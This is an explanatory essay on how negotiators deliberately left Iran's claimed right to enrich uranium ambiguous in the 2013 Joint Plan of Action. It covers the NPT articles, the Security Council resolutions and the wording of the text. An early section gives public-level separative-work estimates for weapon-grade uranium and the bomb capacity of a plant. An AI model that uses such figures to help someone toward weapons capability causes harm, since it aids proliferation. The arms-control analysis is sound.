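# Deliberate ambiguity over a right to enrich uranium in the 2013 Joint Plan of Action and Resolution 2231

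## Uranium enrichment, the treaty and the Security Council's demands

The Joint Plan of Action was an interim agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, reached in Geneva on 24 November 2013 by Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It envisaged a "mutually defined enrichment programme" in Iran. Iran maintained that it had a right to enrich uranium, and the United States maintained that it did not. The negotiators left the disagreement unresolved and chose wording that both governments could accept, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. In July 2015 the same states concluded a long-term agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The United Nations Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending the Council's earlier demands that Iran stop enriching, again without deciding whether Iran had a right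 to do so.

### What a centrifuge plant does

Mined uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and enrichment means raising its share. The isotopes react chemically in the same way, so engineers have to separate them using physical differences that come from uranium-238's three extra neutrons.

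*On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist John Holdren, describes how centrifuges enrich uranium. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into a cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, in which each centrifuge passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the one before.

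The level of enrichment determines what uranium can be used for. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and the 2015 deal's 3.67% cap on Iran falls within that range. Some research reactors use fuel enriched to about 20%, including the Tehran Research Reactor, a small American-supplied reactor that makes medical isotopes. Iran cited this reactor as the reason when it began enriching to 20% in February 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*. Twenty per cent is also the conventional border between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium. Iran later enriched to 60%, which Holdren notes is already enough for a bomb, though a heavier or weaker one than higher enrichment would allow. Weapon designers prefer uranium above 90%, and 93% is often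 given as the ideal.

Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. Counting atoms shows roughly why. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 19 at 5% enrichment, 4 at 20% and less than a tenth of one at 93%. Nearly all the unwanted atoms are gone by 20%, so the later stages have far less material to process. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium might end up as 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, 26 kilograms of research-reactor fuel or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material.

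For an exact figure engineers use the separative work unit, or SWU, whose formula appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*. If a plant splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

SWU = W·V(x_w) + P·V(x_p) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x)/x)

and each x is the share of uranium-235 in the waste, product or feed. Holdren sets the waste at 0.3% and finds that a kilogram of uranium at 93%, made from natural uranium, costs about 202 SWU. He then asks how much of that work remains if the plant starts from material that somebody has already enriched. His results are below; the row for 20% comes from putting that level into the same formula.

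| Starting material | Work left per kilogram at 93% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 202 SWU | none |
| Power-reactor fuel, 5% | 58 SWU | 71% |
| Research-reactor fuel, 20% | about 20 SWU | about 90% |
| Uranium at 60% | 5.3 SWU | 97% |

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment*, a country that has mastered centrifuges can rearrange its cascades to make either reactor fuel or the roughly 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium that is enough for a bomb. Holdren puts the enrichment work needed to fuel one large power reactor for a year at about 146,000 separative work units (SWU), and the work needed for one gun-type bomb, the simplest design, at about 10,000 SWU. A plant built to fuel a single reactor could therefore, in theory, enrich enough uranium for about fifteen such bombs a year, or about twice as many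 of a more efficient design.

Holdren estimates that Iran's enrichment plants could deliver 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year before the United States struck them in June 2025. That was too little to fuel Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian-supplied fuel anyway, but enough for at least six gun-type bombs a year. He lists three possible motives, and thinks a combination most likely: a weapons option, a hedge against Russia cutting off the fuel, and a first step towards fuelling future reactors at home. Inspectors can measure what a plant is making today, but they can't tell from it what its owner will want in five years. The dispute over Iran has therefore always been partly about enrichment levels and stockpiles and partly about whether Iran may run such a plant at all.

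### Articles I to IV of the NPT

The law on that last point starts with the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, of 1968. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party, including Iran, is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

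Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive or make such weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept its safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The article also lets states supply others with equipment for producing "special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium, so long as safeguards apply to that material. Safeguards must comply with Article IV and must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

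Iran and the United States disagreed over a phrase in Article IV. The article's first paragraph states that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all the parties to peaceful "research, production and use" of nuclear energy. They hold the right "without discrimination", as long as they conform with Articles I and II. The second paragraph adds a duty to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

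The word "enrichment" does not appear anywhere in the treaty. Iran reads the right in Article IV as covering it, and the United States does not. The paragraph ties that right to Articles I and II, the promises about weapons, but does not mention Article III, the promise about inspections. This omission is a smaller point in the dispute, but it is relevant because Iran's troubles began with breaches of its inspection agreement.

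### From requests to orders

After those breaches came to light in 2003, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, asked Iran to suspend enrichment while inspectors investigated. Iran agreed in November 2003, kept to the suspension only intermittently, and accepted a stricter version in November 2004 after talks with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The board welcomed this in its resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). It criticised Iran's "policy of concealment" up to October 2003, but described the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure, not a legal obligation".

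The arrangement lasted less than a year. In August 2005 the three European governments offered Iran guaranteed reactor fuel in return for a commitment, open to review after ten years, not to pursue enrichment and related technologies. Iran rejected the offer within days, saying that it did not recognise Iran's right to enrich, and resumed converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges need.

Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, thought Iran had not broken the law by resuming the work. Neither the NPT nor the IAEA's statute empowers the agency to make a state suspend such work, so the board could only ask. The Security Council can require a suspension because, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Reed added that under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those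 under any other treaty, including the NPT. On her account, Resolution 1696, which the Council adopted on 31 July 2006, turned the request into an order and made Iran's appeal to Article IV of the NPT irrelevant.

That argument strongly supports the view that Iran had to stop enriching uranium, but it proves less about whether Iran had a right to enrich. A binding order to suspend enrichment is equally consistent with Iran having had a right that the Council temporarily overrode and with Iran having had no such right.

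Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted five more resolutions on the subject. The dates, votes and contents below follow the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. Along with enrichment, the Council addressed reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is the other route to a bomb.

| Resolution | Date and vote | On enrichment | What came with it |
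|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006; 14 to 1 (Qatar against) | Demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research | A deadline of 31 August and a warning of sanctions |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006; unanimous | Required the suspension again and extended it to heavy-water projects | First sanctions: nuclear and missile goods, frozen assets |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007; unanimous | Called on Iran to take the steps in 1737 | More frozen assets, limits on arms trade |
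| 1803 | 3 March 2008; 14 to 0 (Indonesia abstained) | Affirmed the decision in 1737 | Travel bans, cargo inspections |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008; unanimous | Called on Iran to comply with the earlier resolutions | Nothing new |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010; 12 to 2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstained) | Repeated the demand for a halt | Embargo on major weapons, ban on ballistic-missile activity |

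The resolutions differ in legal weight. The Council adopted Resolution 1696 under Article 40 of the Charter, which lets it "call upon" parties to take provisional measures, and Iran might have argued on a technicality that a call is not a decision. The Council removed that argument by adopting Resolution 1737 under Article 41, which covers sanctions. When the UN Security Council (2008) returned to the suspension in Resolution 1803, it referred to "its decision" that Iran shall comply. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1835* (2008) is a single page that invokes no enforcement power and refers back to the four earlier resolutions.

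Iran kept enriching uranium despite the Security Council's demands that it suspend enrichment. The demands remained in force until Resolution 2231 conditionally terminated them under the 2015 deal. They returned in September 2025 after France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the resolution's procedure for restoring them.

The Security Council told Iran to suspend enrichment, not to give it up permanently. In Resolution 1803 it undertook to pause the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, so that talks could take place, and to end them once Iran had met all its obligations. The resolution's preamble recalls the right of NPT parties to peaceful nuclear energy, in words close to Article IV. It also notes the six powers' assurance that they would treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state once confidence in its peaceful nature returned. An Iranian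 diplomat could take this to include enrichment, since Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil are all non-nuclear-weapon states with enrichment plants. An American diplomat could reply that the assurance does not mention enrichment, let alone a right to it. The Council therefore neither affirmed nor denied that Iran had a right to enrich, even while ordering it to suspend enrichment.

### Constructive ambiguity and what it resembles

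Constructive ambiguity is wording chosen so that parties who disagree can each accept it under their own reading. The drafters must know about the disagreement, and the wording must support both readings well enough for each side to defend its own in public.

Suppose a farmer drives his cattle across a neighbour's field. He claims a right of way, but she says he crosses only with her permission. They sign an agreement that the cattle "will continue to cross by the north gate, at hours the two families agree". He tells his family that the word "continue" acknowledges his right of way. She tells hers that he has only permission, because he needs her agreement about the hours. When they signed, each knew what the other would tell their family.

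Careless vagueness can look identical to deliberate ambiguity on the page. Suppose the paper had allowed "livestock" to cross, and neither party had thought about geese. When the geese arrive, the parties quarrel over what the word means, but its vagueness did not help them reach the agreement, because nobody had noticed it. Readers often cannot tell the two cases apart from the words alone and need evidence of what the drafters knew.

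Postponing an issue is more candid than wording it ambiguously. The neighbours might have written that a surveyor would decide after the harvest whether a right of way exists, and that the cattle could cross until then. Both would then admit that the question was open, and neither could claim to have won it. Negotiators can also use both methods in one text, leaving some issues to a later negotiation and wording others so that each side reads them its own way.

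The device closest to constructive ambiguity is the "without prejudice" clause, which leaves both sides' legal positions untouched. The farmer and his neighbour could have agreed that the cattle may cross this summer and that the crossing proves nothing for or against a right of way. Neither could later use that agreement as evidence, whereas both will use a constructively ambiguous one. Article 40 of the Charter, the basis of Resolution 1696, contains such a clause, under which provisional measures are "without prejudice to the rights, claims, or position of the parties concerned". Iran could therefore have obeyed that first demand in the summer of 2006 and stopped its centrifuges without giving up its claim to a right to run them.

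## How the 2013 wording was negotiated and what it says

In Istanbul in January 2011, Iran's negotiators instead demanded that the six powers recognise a right to enrich and drop all sanctions before talks on the nuclear programme could begin. The formal negotiations made no headway for the next two years. Progress came through Oman, whose ruler, Sultan Qaboos, was on good terms with both Tehran and Washington.

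### The channel through Oman

Stuart Eizenstat, in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, dates the first secret U.S.-Iranian meeting to July 2012 in Muscat, Oman. Jake Sullivan, then an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, told the Harvard Kennedy School that she and President Obama had asked him to go. The meeting broke down over the right to enrich. The Iranians insisted that the NPT gave them that right, and the Americans replied that Iran could import enriched uranium but not make it. Iran did not want to depend on foreign suppliers again, because they had cut it off after the 1979 revolution.

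Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister at the time, recalled that the Americans were astonished the Iranians had come at all. He quoted them as saying "We thought Oman was joking" in an interview in Informed Comment (2015). Salehi says William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led that first American delegation. Burns dates the start of his talks to March 2013, so Salehi has probably merged two meetings.

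Burns arrived in March 2013 with a new position. Robert Einhorn, a former member of the American team, told Al-Monitor (2014) that the message to Iran was "we are prepared to accept a limited enrichment program", provided the rest of the deal was acceptable. According to Eizenstat, Burns told the Iranians that they would have to take serious steps to show that the programme could not serve military ends. Ali Asghar Khaji, the deputy foreign minister who led the Iranian side, took offence at the American talk of carrots and sticks ("Iranians are not donkeys!"). He wanted the United States to recognise formally that Iran had a right to enrich, so that enrichment would not be an American concession. Burns refused. Eight months before the Geneva agreement, the Americans had therefore conditionally accepted that Iran might enrich. The two sides still had to settle the size of the programme, the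 conditions, and what to call it.

The United States had several reasons to accept limited enrichment in Iran. In *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran*, Burns (2015) wrote that in a perfect world there would be no enrichment in Iran, but that nobody could "wish or bomb away" what its engineers had learned. Eizenstat adds that the other five powers already favoured allowing limited enrichment, and that Obama expected air strikes to delay the programme by three years at most. Iran was under pressure too. Burns (2015) recalled that by early 2013 its oil exports and the value of its currency had both fallen by half. Wendy Sherman, who led the American delegation in the six-power talks, told Pazzanese (2015), in *Inside the Iran nuclear deal*, that Iran never wanted to give up its programme, so the fundamental issue was whether other countries would agree to a limited one under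 intrusive inspection.

The Iranians who came in March were authorized only to explore, according to *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (Burns, 2016). That changed after Hassan Rouhani won the presidential election in June, having campaigned on settling the nuclear dispute. His foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, sent two experienced deputies, Abbas Araghchi and Majid Ravanchi. In September they agreed with Burns's team to proceed in two phases, a short freeze followed by a long-term settlement. The two sides were much further apart on money. Iran wanted all $18 billion of its frozen oil revenue, and the Americans would release at most $4 billion. Two days of talks in October still produced a draft interim agreement. Sherman then told the other five powers about it, and they were annoyed that the Americans had kept the channel from them.

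Accounts differ on how much of the final text came from Oman. On the night of the agreement, a senior American official told reporters that the American and Iranian governments had held a few discussions since Rouhani's election, and that the six powers and Iran had negotiated the text itself in Geneva (The White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on First Step Agreement*). But AP (2013) reported at least five secret meetings since March and described much of the later six-power diplomacy as "incorporating and formalizing" what those meetings had achieved. A column on the Belfer Center's website described the draft that the other foreign ministers received as almost a fait accompli. Sherman's later account supports AP's on the agreement as a whole, since she told Pazzanese that the Oman draft became a basis for the negotiation. The official was probably closer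 to the truth about the enrichment wording, because the parties were still arguing over it in Geneva in the last week.

### Two rounds in Geneva

The State Department (2013) briefed reporters in Geneva on 6 November, the evening before the first of the two rounds. A senior official said the United States would discuss an enrichment programme but not a right, because there was "a very big difference between right and program". When a country calls enrichment a right, the official said, "it means you can't put any limitations on it", stop it or question it. The United States thought that no country had such a right, and that any country's programme should face questions about its purpose and need. The official overstated what a right is, since even the right in Article IV is subject to Articles I and II, but the remarks do explain what the Americans feared they would lose by accepting the word.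 When a reporter asked whether the United States might accept Iranian enrichment after a final agreement, the official replied that "we have not gotten to the end of this story", although Burns had told the Iranians in March that it might.

The round ended on 10 November without an agreement, and many reports blamed France. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, had publicly objected to the draft's terms on continued enrichment and its weak limits on the heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak, according to Common Dreams (2013). The reactor's used fuel would contain plutonium, which could give Iran a second route to a bomb. After the talks, Secretary of State John Kerry (2013) called the reactor "a very central issue" and said that the Americans had come with "bracketed language", meaning passages that negotiators keep in square brackets until they agree on them.

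American officials blamed Iran. They said that all six powers, including France, had united behind a proposal on the Saturday and that the Iranians had needed to consult Tehran before accepting it. Rappler reported that Zarif complained of "putting a spin on the reality". These versions are compatible. Eizenstat writes that the six powers' jointly revised draft was harsher than the earlier one and upset Zarif, who told Kerry he doubted Tehran would accept it. France may therefore have obtained tougher terms that Iran then declined.

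The right to enrich was one of the unresolved points. In The New York Times' *Iran Balked at Language of Draft Nuclear Deal, Western Diplomats Say* (2013), diplomats described Iran's insistence on formal recognition of that right as a major obstacle, and some thought that only "a handful of words" still separated the sides. The United States was by then ready to let Iran enrich to 3.5% during the interim period, so the two governments were closer on enrichment itself than on whether to call it a right. Kerry told the BBC that they had been "separated by four or five different formulations of a particular concept", according to The Iran Primer's *Geneva Talks* (2013). He did not name the concept, and it could have concerned the Arak reactor rather than enrichment.

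Neither government softened its position in public. Rouhani told the Iranian parliament on 10 November that Iran's red lines included "the right to enrich uranium on Iranian soil". Kerry said in Abu Dhabi the next day that no nation had an "existing right to enrich".

Zarif found a way around this a few days before the second round. He told an Iranian news agency that "Iran's enrichment right does not need recognition" because it was already an inseparable right under the NPT, and that he expected other countries only to respect it. The Iran Primer (2013) took this as a hint of compromise. But Press TV (2013), an Iranian state broadcaster, quoted him as calling a full suspension of enrichment "absolutely our red line" and adding that none of the six powers had asked for one.

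By his argument, Iran lost nothing by signing a text that did not mention a right to enrich, because the right came from the NPT and six foreign governments could neither grant it nor take it away. But a right that needs no recognition is compatible with almost any text, so the text is no longer evidence that the right exists. Iranian leaders later maintained both that the right needed no recognition and that the plan had recognised it.

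When the second round opened on 20 November, a senior US official said that Article IV "neither confers a right nor denies a right" to enrichment, so the United States did not believe the right was inherently there (Daily Alert, *U.S. Official*, 2013). Asked at the same briefing whether negotiators could navigate the issue in an agreement, the official said yes. Silence in the new text would allow Iran to maintain that the NPT had already given it the right, and the United States to maintain that the treaty had not.

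By Saturday 23 November the delegations were considering a compromise that, according to Reuters' *Kerry joins nuclear talks as Iran, powers push for breakthrough* (2013), acknowledged every country's right to civilian nuclear energy without explicitly recognising a right to enrich. A diplomat told Reuters that a right to a peaceful nuclear programme was "open to interpretation". That remark is good evidence that the ambiguity was deliberate, because it came from somebody close to the talks before the agreement was reached. According to VOA, Kerry had told reporters that week that whether Iran might ultimately keep some enrichment "certainly will not be resolved in any first step".

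Late that evening, Araghchi was still asking for more, telling Iranian reporters that the right should be "clearly recognised in the draft agreement", according to Bao Binh Duong's *Iran insists on their right to enrich uranium* (2013). He may have been making a last attempt or speaking to an audience at home. The parties reached agreement at four the next morning without that recognition. In their later interviews, neither Burns nor Sherman said who had proposed the words that settled the matter.

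### The text, phrase by phrase

The plan is about three pages long. It has a preamble describing the goal, a list of first steps covering six months, and a list of the elements of a final agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix C* reproduces the whole text with its endnotes.

In the preamble the parties agree that a comprehensive solution would let Iran "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy" for peaceful ends. The text places this right under "the relevant articles of the NPT" and requires Iran to exercise it consistently with its treaty obligations. An Iranian reader could point out that a country can enjoy only a right it already has, and that the obvious relevant article is Article IV, which in Iran's view covers enrichment. An American reader could accept the same wording because the United States had never denied Iran a right to nuclear energy. At the briefing of 6 November,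 the official had said that Iranians would have that right once their country met its international obligations.

The 2013 wording differs from Article IV in two ways, both of which suited the Americans. It omits the word "inalienable", and it makes the right conditional on Iran's "obligations" in general, which include inspections, rather than on Articles I and II alone.

The central phrase is in the next sentence, which states that the comprehensive solution "would involve a mutually defined enrichment programme". Iran could take this to mean that the final agreement would include enrichment in Iran, since zero enrichment would hardly be a programme, and that the parties had only to define how much. The United States could stress "mutually". If both sides have to define the programme, Iran has none under the agreement until the Americans consent to its definition, and a country does not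 normally need another's consent to exercise a right. The word "programme" also describes a fact without recognising a right, as when the official said on 6 November that Iran had an enrichment programme "whether one thinks they have a right to it or not".

The drafters kept the words "right" and "enrichment" in separate clauses throughout the plan. In the preamble, "right" appears in the sentence on nuclear energy, and the enrichment programme has its own sentence beside it. The list for the final agreement also has separate items for "rights and obligations" and the enrichment programme. Iran could read the two preamble sentences together and treat the enrichment programme as part of the right to nuclear energy. The Americans could reply that the drafters would have linked enrichment to the right if they had meant to.

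The preamble describes a programme with "practical limits", and the list of elements for the final agreement says its parameters must be "consistent with practical needs". The limits were to cover the scope and level of enrichment, capacity, location and stocks. Iran could accept "practical" limits as a matter of convenience rather than a legal obligation, and could define its needs generously. Its plants could not fuel even one large power reactor, so a plan to fuel its own reactors would justify a large expansion. The Americans could answer that Iran's present needs were small because Russia already fuelled Bushehr. They could also cite another item in the list, "the supply of modern nuclear fuel", since buying fuel would reduce Iran's need to make it. Iran was still arguing from need in February 2026, when its negotiators gave the Americans a proposal for a "needs-based" programme, according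 to The Times of Israel's *Inside story Iranians 'twisted themselves into pretzels' on enrichment*.

The item on enrichment ends with the words "for a period to be agreed upon", but it is unclear what they modify. Iran could read them as applying only to the limits, which would expire while the programme continued. If the phrase applied to the whole arrangement, as the Americans could argue, they had agreed to an enrichment programme only for that period, and they could also ask for the period to be very long.

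Under the plan's last sentence, other governments will treat Iran's programme "in the same manner" as the programmes of the NPT's other non-nuclear-weapon states once Iran has carried out the final agreement for its full duration. An Iranian diplomat would think of the states in that group that already enrich, such as Japan and Germany. If Iran may one day do the same, the limits in the meantime look like a temporary restriction on something it is entitled to. But most countries with nuclear power do not enrich, as the American official had observed on 6 November, and in the American view none of them has a right to, so equal treatment would not give Iran one either.

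This promise was still a real gain for Iran. The six powers' similar assurance of 2008 depended on renewed confidence in the programme, which other governments would judge. The 2013 promise depended on Iran carrying out an agreement until an end date, which Iran could predict without having to win the Americans' confidence.

The principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" appears in the preamble and again in a note to the final list. It applies to the final agreement and any intermediate steps, but not to the first six months. The White House relied on it heavily on the night of the agreement. An official said that because nothing about the final state was agreed, Iran could not treat any part of it as settled, including enrichment. The principle also protected Iran, which had not finally accepted the list's limits on its centrifuges or its stricter inspections and could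 withdraw its consent to them if the talks failed. Iran could also argue that the negotiators had already described what "everything" would contain, and that this included enrichment.

The preamble also mentions "addressing the UN Security Council resolutions", with the aim of bringing the Council's work on the matter to a satisfactory conclusion. "Addressing" was chosen as carefully as "mutually defined", because neither "comply with" nor "terminate" would have suited both Iran and the United States. The resolutions required Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran had long called them illegal, and under this wording it could address them by getting them ended. *Geneva Deal I*, from The Iran Primer, reprints the White House's fact sheet on the plan, which presented the phrase as Iran's acknowledgement that it had to deal with every one of the resolutions.

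### Changing one word at a time

The exact words mattered in the central sentence, "This comprehensive solution would involve a mutually defined enrichment programme". If "right" replaced "programme", the United States could no longer sign, because the sentence would presuppose that an enrichment right exists. Iran probably still could, because it would gain the recognition that Khaji had sought in March and Araghchi was seeking on the last evening, though it might dislike the idea that foreigners should help define an inalienable right.

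If the text kept "programme" but replaced "a mutually defined" with "Iran's", the solution "would involve Iran's enrichment programme". The United States still could not sign, but for a different reason. The sentence would not assert a right, and the Americans had openly admitted that Iran had a programme, but it would carry the existing programme into the final agreement without American consent to its size. On the night of the agreement, the White House insisted that Iran could not treat the first step as a permanent acknowledgement of its current capability. If the text also replaced "programme" with "right", the phrase would become "Iran's enrichment right", and the Americans would have to give up their position completely.

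A third possible change, to "an enrichment programme permitted by the six powers", would have led Iran to refuse even if the number of centrifuges and the limits stayed the same, because Khaji had objected to treating enrichment as a concession from others. "Mutually defined" gives the United States a veto over the content of the programme without describing it as something Iran was permitted to have.

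### Exact limits for six months

The plan was specific, however, about most of what Iran had to do in the first step. The measures below come from the plan, its endnotes and the White House fact sheet.

| Subject | Iran's measures for six months |
|---|---|
| Level of enrichment | Enrich nothing above 5% |
| Stock enriched to nearly 20% | Keep half as oxide, to make fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor; dilute the rest to 5% or less |
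| Stock enriched to about 3.5% | Convert new material to oxide, so that the stock is no larger at the end than at the start |
| Natanz, the larger plant | Leave roughly half the installed centrifuges idle |
| Fordow, the underground plant | Leave 12 of 16 cascades idle and enrich to no more than 5% in the other four |
| New equipment | Replace only broken centrifuges, with the same type; open no new enrichment sites |
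| Arak reactor | Do not start it, bring fuel or heavy water to the site, or install the remaining components |
| Inspection | Admit IAEA inspectors daily to Natanz and Fordow, and on agreed terms to centrifuge workshops, mines and mills |

Diluting uranium enriched to 20% undoes most of the enrichment work. Iran kept half of the material as oxide, which is a solid. Centrifuges need a gas, so Iran could not enrich the oxide further without converting it back to a gas. The plan therefore ruled out a "reconversion line", the equipment for that conversion.

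Inspectors could check nearly all of this by measuring or counting. They could report a fifth cascade running at Fordow, for example, without interpreting Article IV. In return, the six powers paused their efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further and suspended some sanctions. The White House valued the relief at about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of Iran's own oil revenue. The total was close to the American maximum in Muscat and far below the $18 billion Iran had wanted.

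The drafters took care over how each government would describe the same act. Under the plan, both sides undertake "voluntary measures". Iran "announces" that it will not enrich above 5%, and it "has decided" to convert new material to oxide. The White House fact sheet says Iran "has committed" to these steps. A government that believes it has a right to enrich can announce that it will hold back for a while, much as Iran did in 2004, when the IAEA's board called its suspension voluntary. A government that denies the right would rather say "committed", though the practical limits on enrichment are the same under either wording.

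The provision on research was looser than the other practical provisions. Iran could continue its "current enrichment R&D practices", so long as their purpose was not to accumulate enriched uranium. The fact sheet described a stricter limit, under which Iran would not use next-generation centrifuges to enrich uranium at all. Research was the hardest area to limit with a number, and it mattered most for how quickly Iran could enrich in later years.

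The first step was to last six months, and the parties could extend it only by mutual consent. They aimed to finish negotiating the final agreement and begin implementing it within a year. They missed that target and extended the talks more than once, so Iran kept enriching to 5% under an interim arrangement until they reached the 2015 deal.

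## Iran's reading: the right exists and was acknowledged

Iranian leaders told their public that Iran already had a right to enrich uranium, which the NPT protected, and that the six powers had now acknowledged it in the 2013 plan. Rouhani had asked for that acknowledgement two months earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he said that others must accept and respect Iran's right to enrichment on its own soil (UN News 2013). The leaders' two claims are separate, since someone could think that the NPT covers enrichment and still deny that anybody conceded the point in Geneva.

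### From Article IV to enrichment

Under Article IV(1) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nobody may interpret the treaty as "affecting" the right of all the parties to nuclear energy, which suggests that they had this right before they signed and did not get it from the treaty. The drafters also called the right inalienable. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, takes the word to mean that a holder can neither lose the right nor give it away. If so, Iran did not weaken its position by suspending enrichment in 2003 and 2004, and no later agreement could make the right depend on another government's consent.

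The right extends to "research, production and use" of nuclear energy. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, so Iran counts making the fuel as part of producing the energy. But "production" could mean only generating electricity, which a country can do with fuel it has bought. Iran's best answer is Article III, which lets states sell non-nuclear-weapon states equipment for producing special fissionable material, for peaceful purposes and under safeguards. The drafters are unlikely to have set terms for selling enrichment equipment to countries that were not allowed to use it.

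All parties to the treaty hold the right "without discrimination". The treaty does not divide non-nuclear-weapon states into those that may enrich and those that may not, and several already enrich. Salehi, by then the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television in December 2013 that Iran's programme would end up "like that of Japan and Germany", two of those states. The translation comes from Mansharof, Kharrazi and Lahat (2014), *The Geneva Joint Plan Of Action*, a collection of Iranian statements published by MEMRI, a Washington institute hostile to Iran's government.

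The NPT also has no article forbidding enrichment under safeguards. International lawyers connect this with the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which Turkey had prosecuted a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey did not need a rule permitting the prosecution, because France could not point to one forbidding it. By the same logic, a government that objects to Iranian enrichment must identify a rule against it. The American law professor Daniel Joyner makes this argument in a book on the treaty, and even the critic who attacked the book in the Hudson Institute's *Misinterpreting the NPT* thought it was the strongest part. However, the *Lotus* principle shows only that Iran may enrich, not that other states must refrain from stopping it.

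American testimony from 1968 supports Iran here. That July, William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee what Article II's ban on manufacturing weapons would cover. He said it would prohibit building a prototype bomb or making components usable only in a bomb, but would allow enriching uranium or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme, so long as the safeguards of Article III applied. Foster's agency had helped negotiate the treaty, and the United States needed the Senate's consent to ratify it. His testimony makes it hard for an American official to argue that safeguarded enrichment is in itself a breach. But Foster said only that the treaty did not prohibit such enrichment, and he did not call it a right.

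Iran relies heavily on what the parties to the NPT agreed at their 2010 conference to review the treaty. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), the review of Article IV confirms that other states should respect each country's choices about peaceful nuclear energy without jeopardising "its fuel cycle policies". A footnote weakens that passage by attributing the whole review to the conference's president, as a record of the discussions to the best of his knowledge. However, nearly the same words appear as Action 47 in the conclusions, which the parties, including the United States, adopted by consensus. Under Action 58, states were to continue discussing shared arrangements for nuclear fuel "without affecting rights under the Treaty" and without prejudice to national fuel-cycle policies.

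On the day of the Geneva agreement, Zarif tweeted that the 2010 conference had "defined" the right in Article IV to include fuel-cycle activities, according to Arms Control Law's *The New Deal Between the P5+1 and Iran* (2013). This overstates what happened, because the parties only promised to respect one another's fuel-cycle policies. Iran could argue more convincingly from the same words that a government can't respect a country's fuel-cycle policy while demanding that the country have no fuel cycle.

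The 2010 text also limits Iran's claim, because it requires the right to nuclear energy to conform with Articles I, II, III and IV. This brings in the inspection duties of Article III, which Article IV does not mention. Foster's testimony was also conditional on safeguards. Iran's case is therefore strongest for periods when inspectors were accounting for its material, as they were under the 2013 plan, and weakest for the years before 2003, when it was concealing work from them.

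### What Rouhani and Zarif claimed for the plan

Rouhani spoke live on Iranian television on 24 November 2013, a few hours after the agreement. English versions of his remarks differ on whether he said the text stated a right to enrich or said that enrichment would continue. Slate quoted him as saying "Let anyone make his own reading", but that "this right is clearly stated in the text of the agreement". In the translations by RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government, and by MEMRI, he called enrichment a right of the Iranian nation, said others could interpret that as they wished, and added that under the text Iran would clearly go on enriching.

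If Slate's version is right, Rouhani misdescribed the plan, whose drafters had kept "right" and "enrichment" in separate clauses. The other version is close to accurate, since Iran did keep enriching to 5% and the final agreement was to involve an enrichment programme. Rouhani made the stronger claim in a letter to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, where the translation is not in doubt. He wrote that global powers had acknowledged the Iranian people's "right to enrichment" after years of trying to deny it. In his reply, printed with the letter in Khamenei (2013), *Supreme Leader's Response to President Rouhani's Letter on Nuclear Negotiations*, Khamenei thanked the negotiators and called their achievement a basis for further measures, but he did not say that anyone had acknowledged the right.

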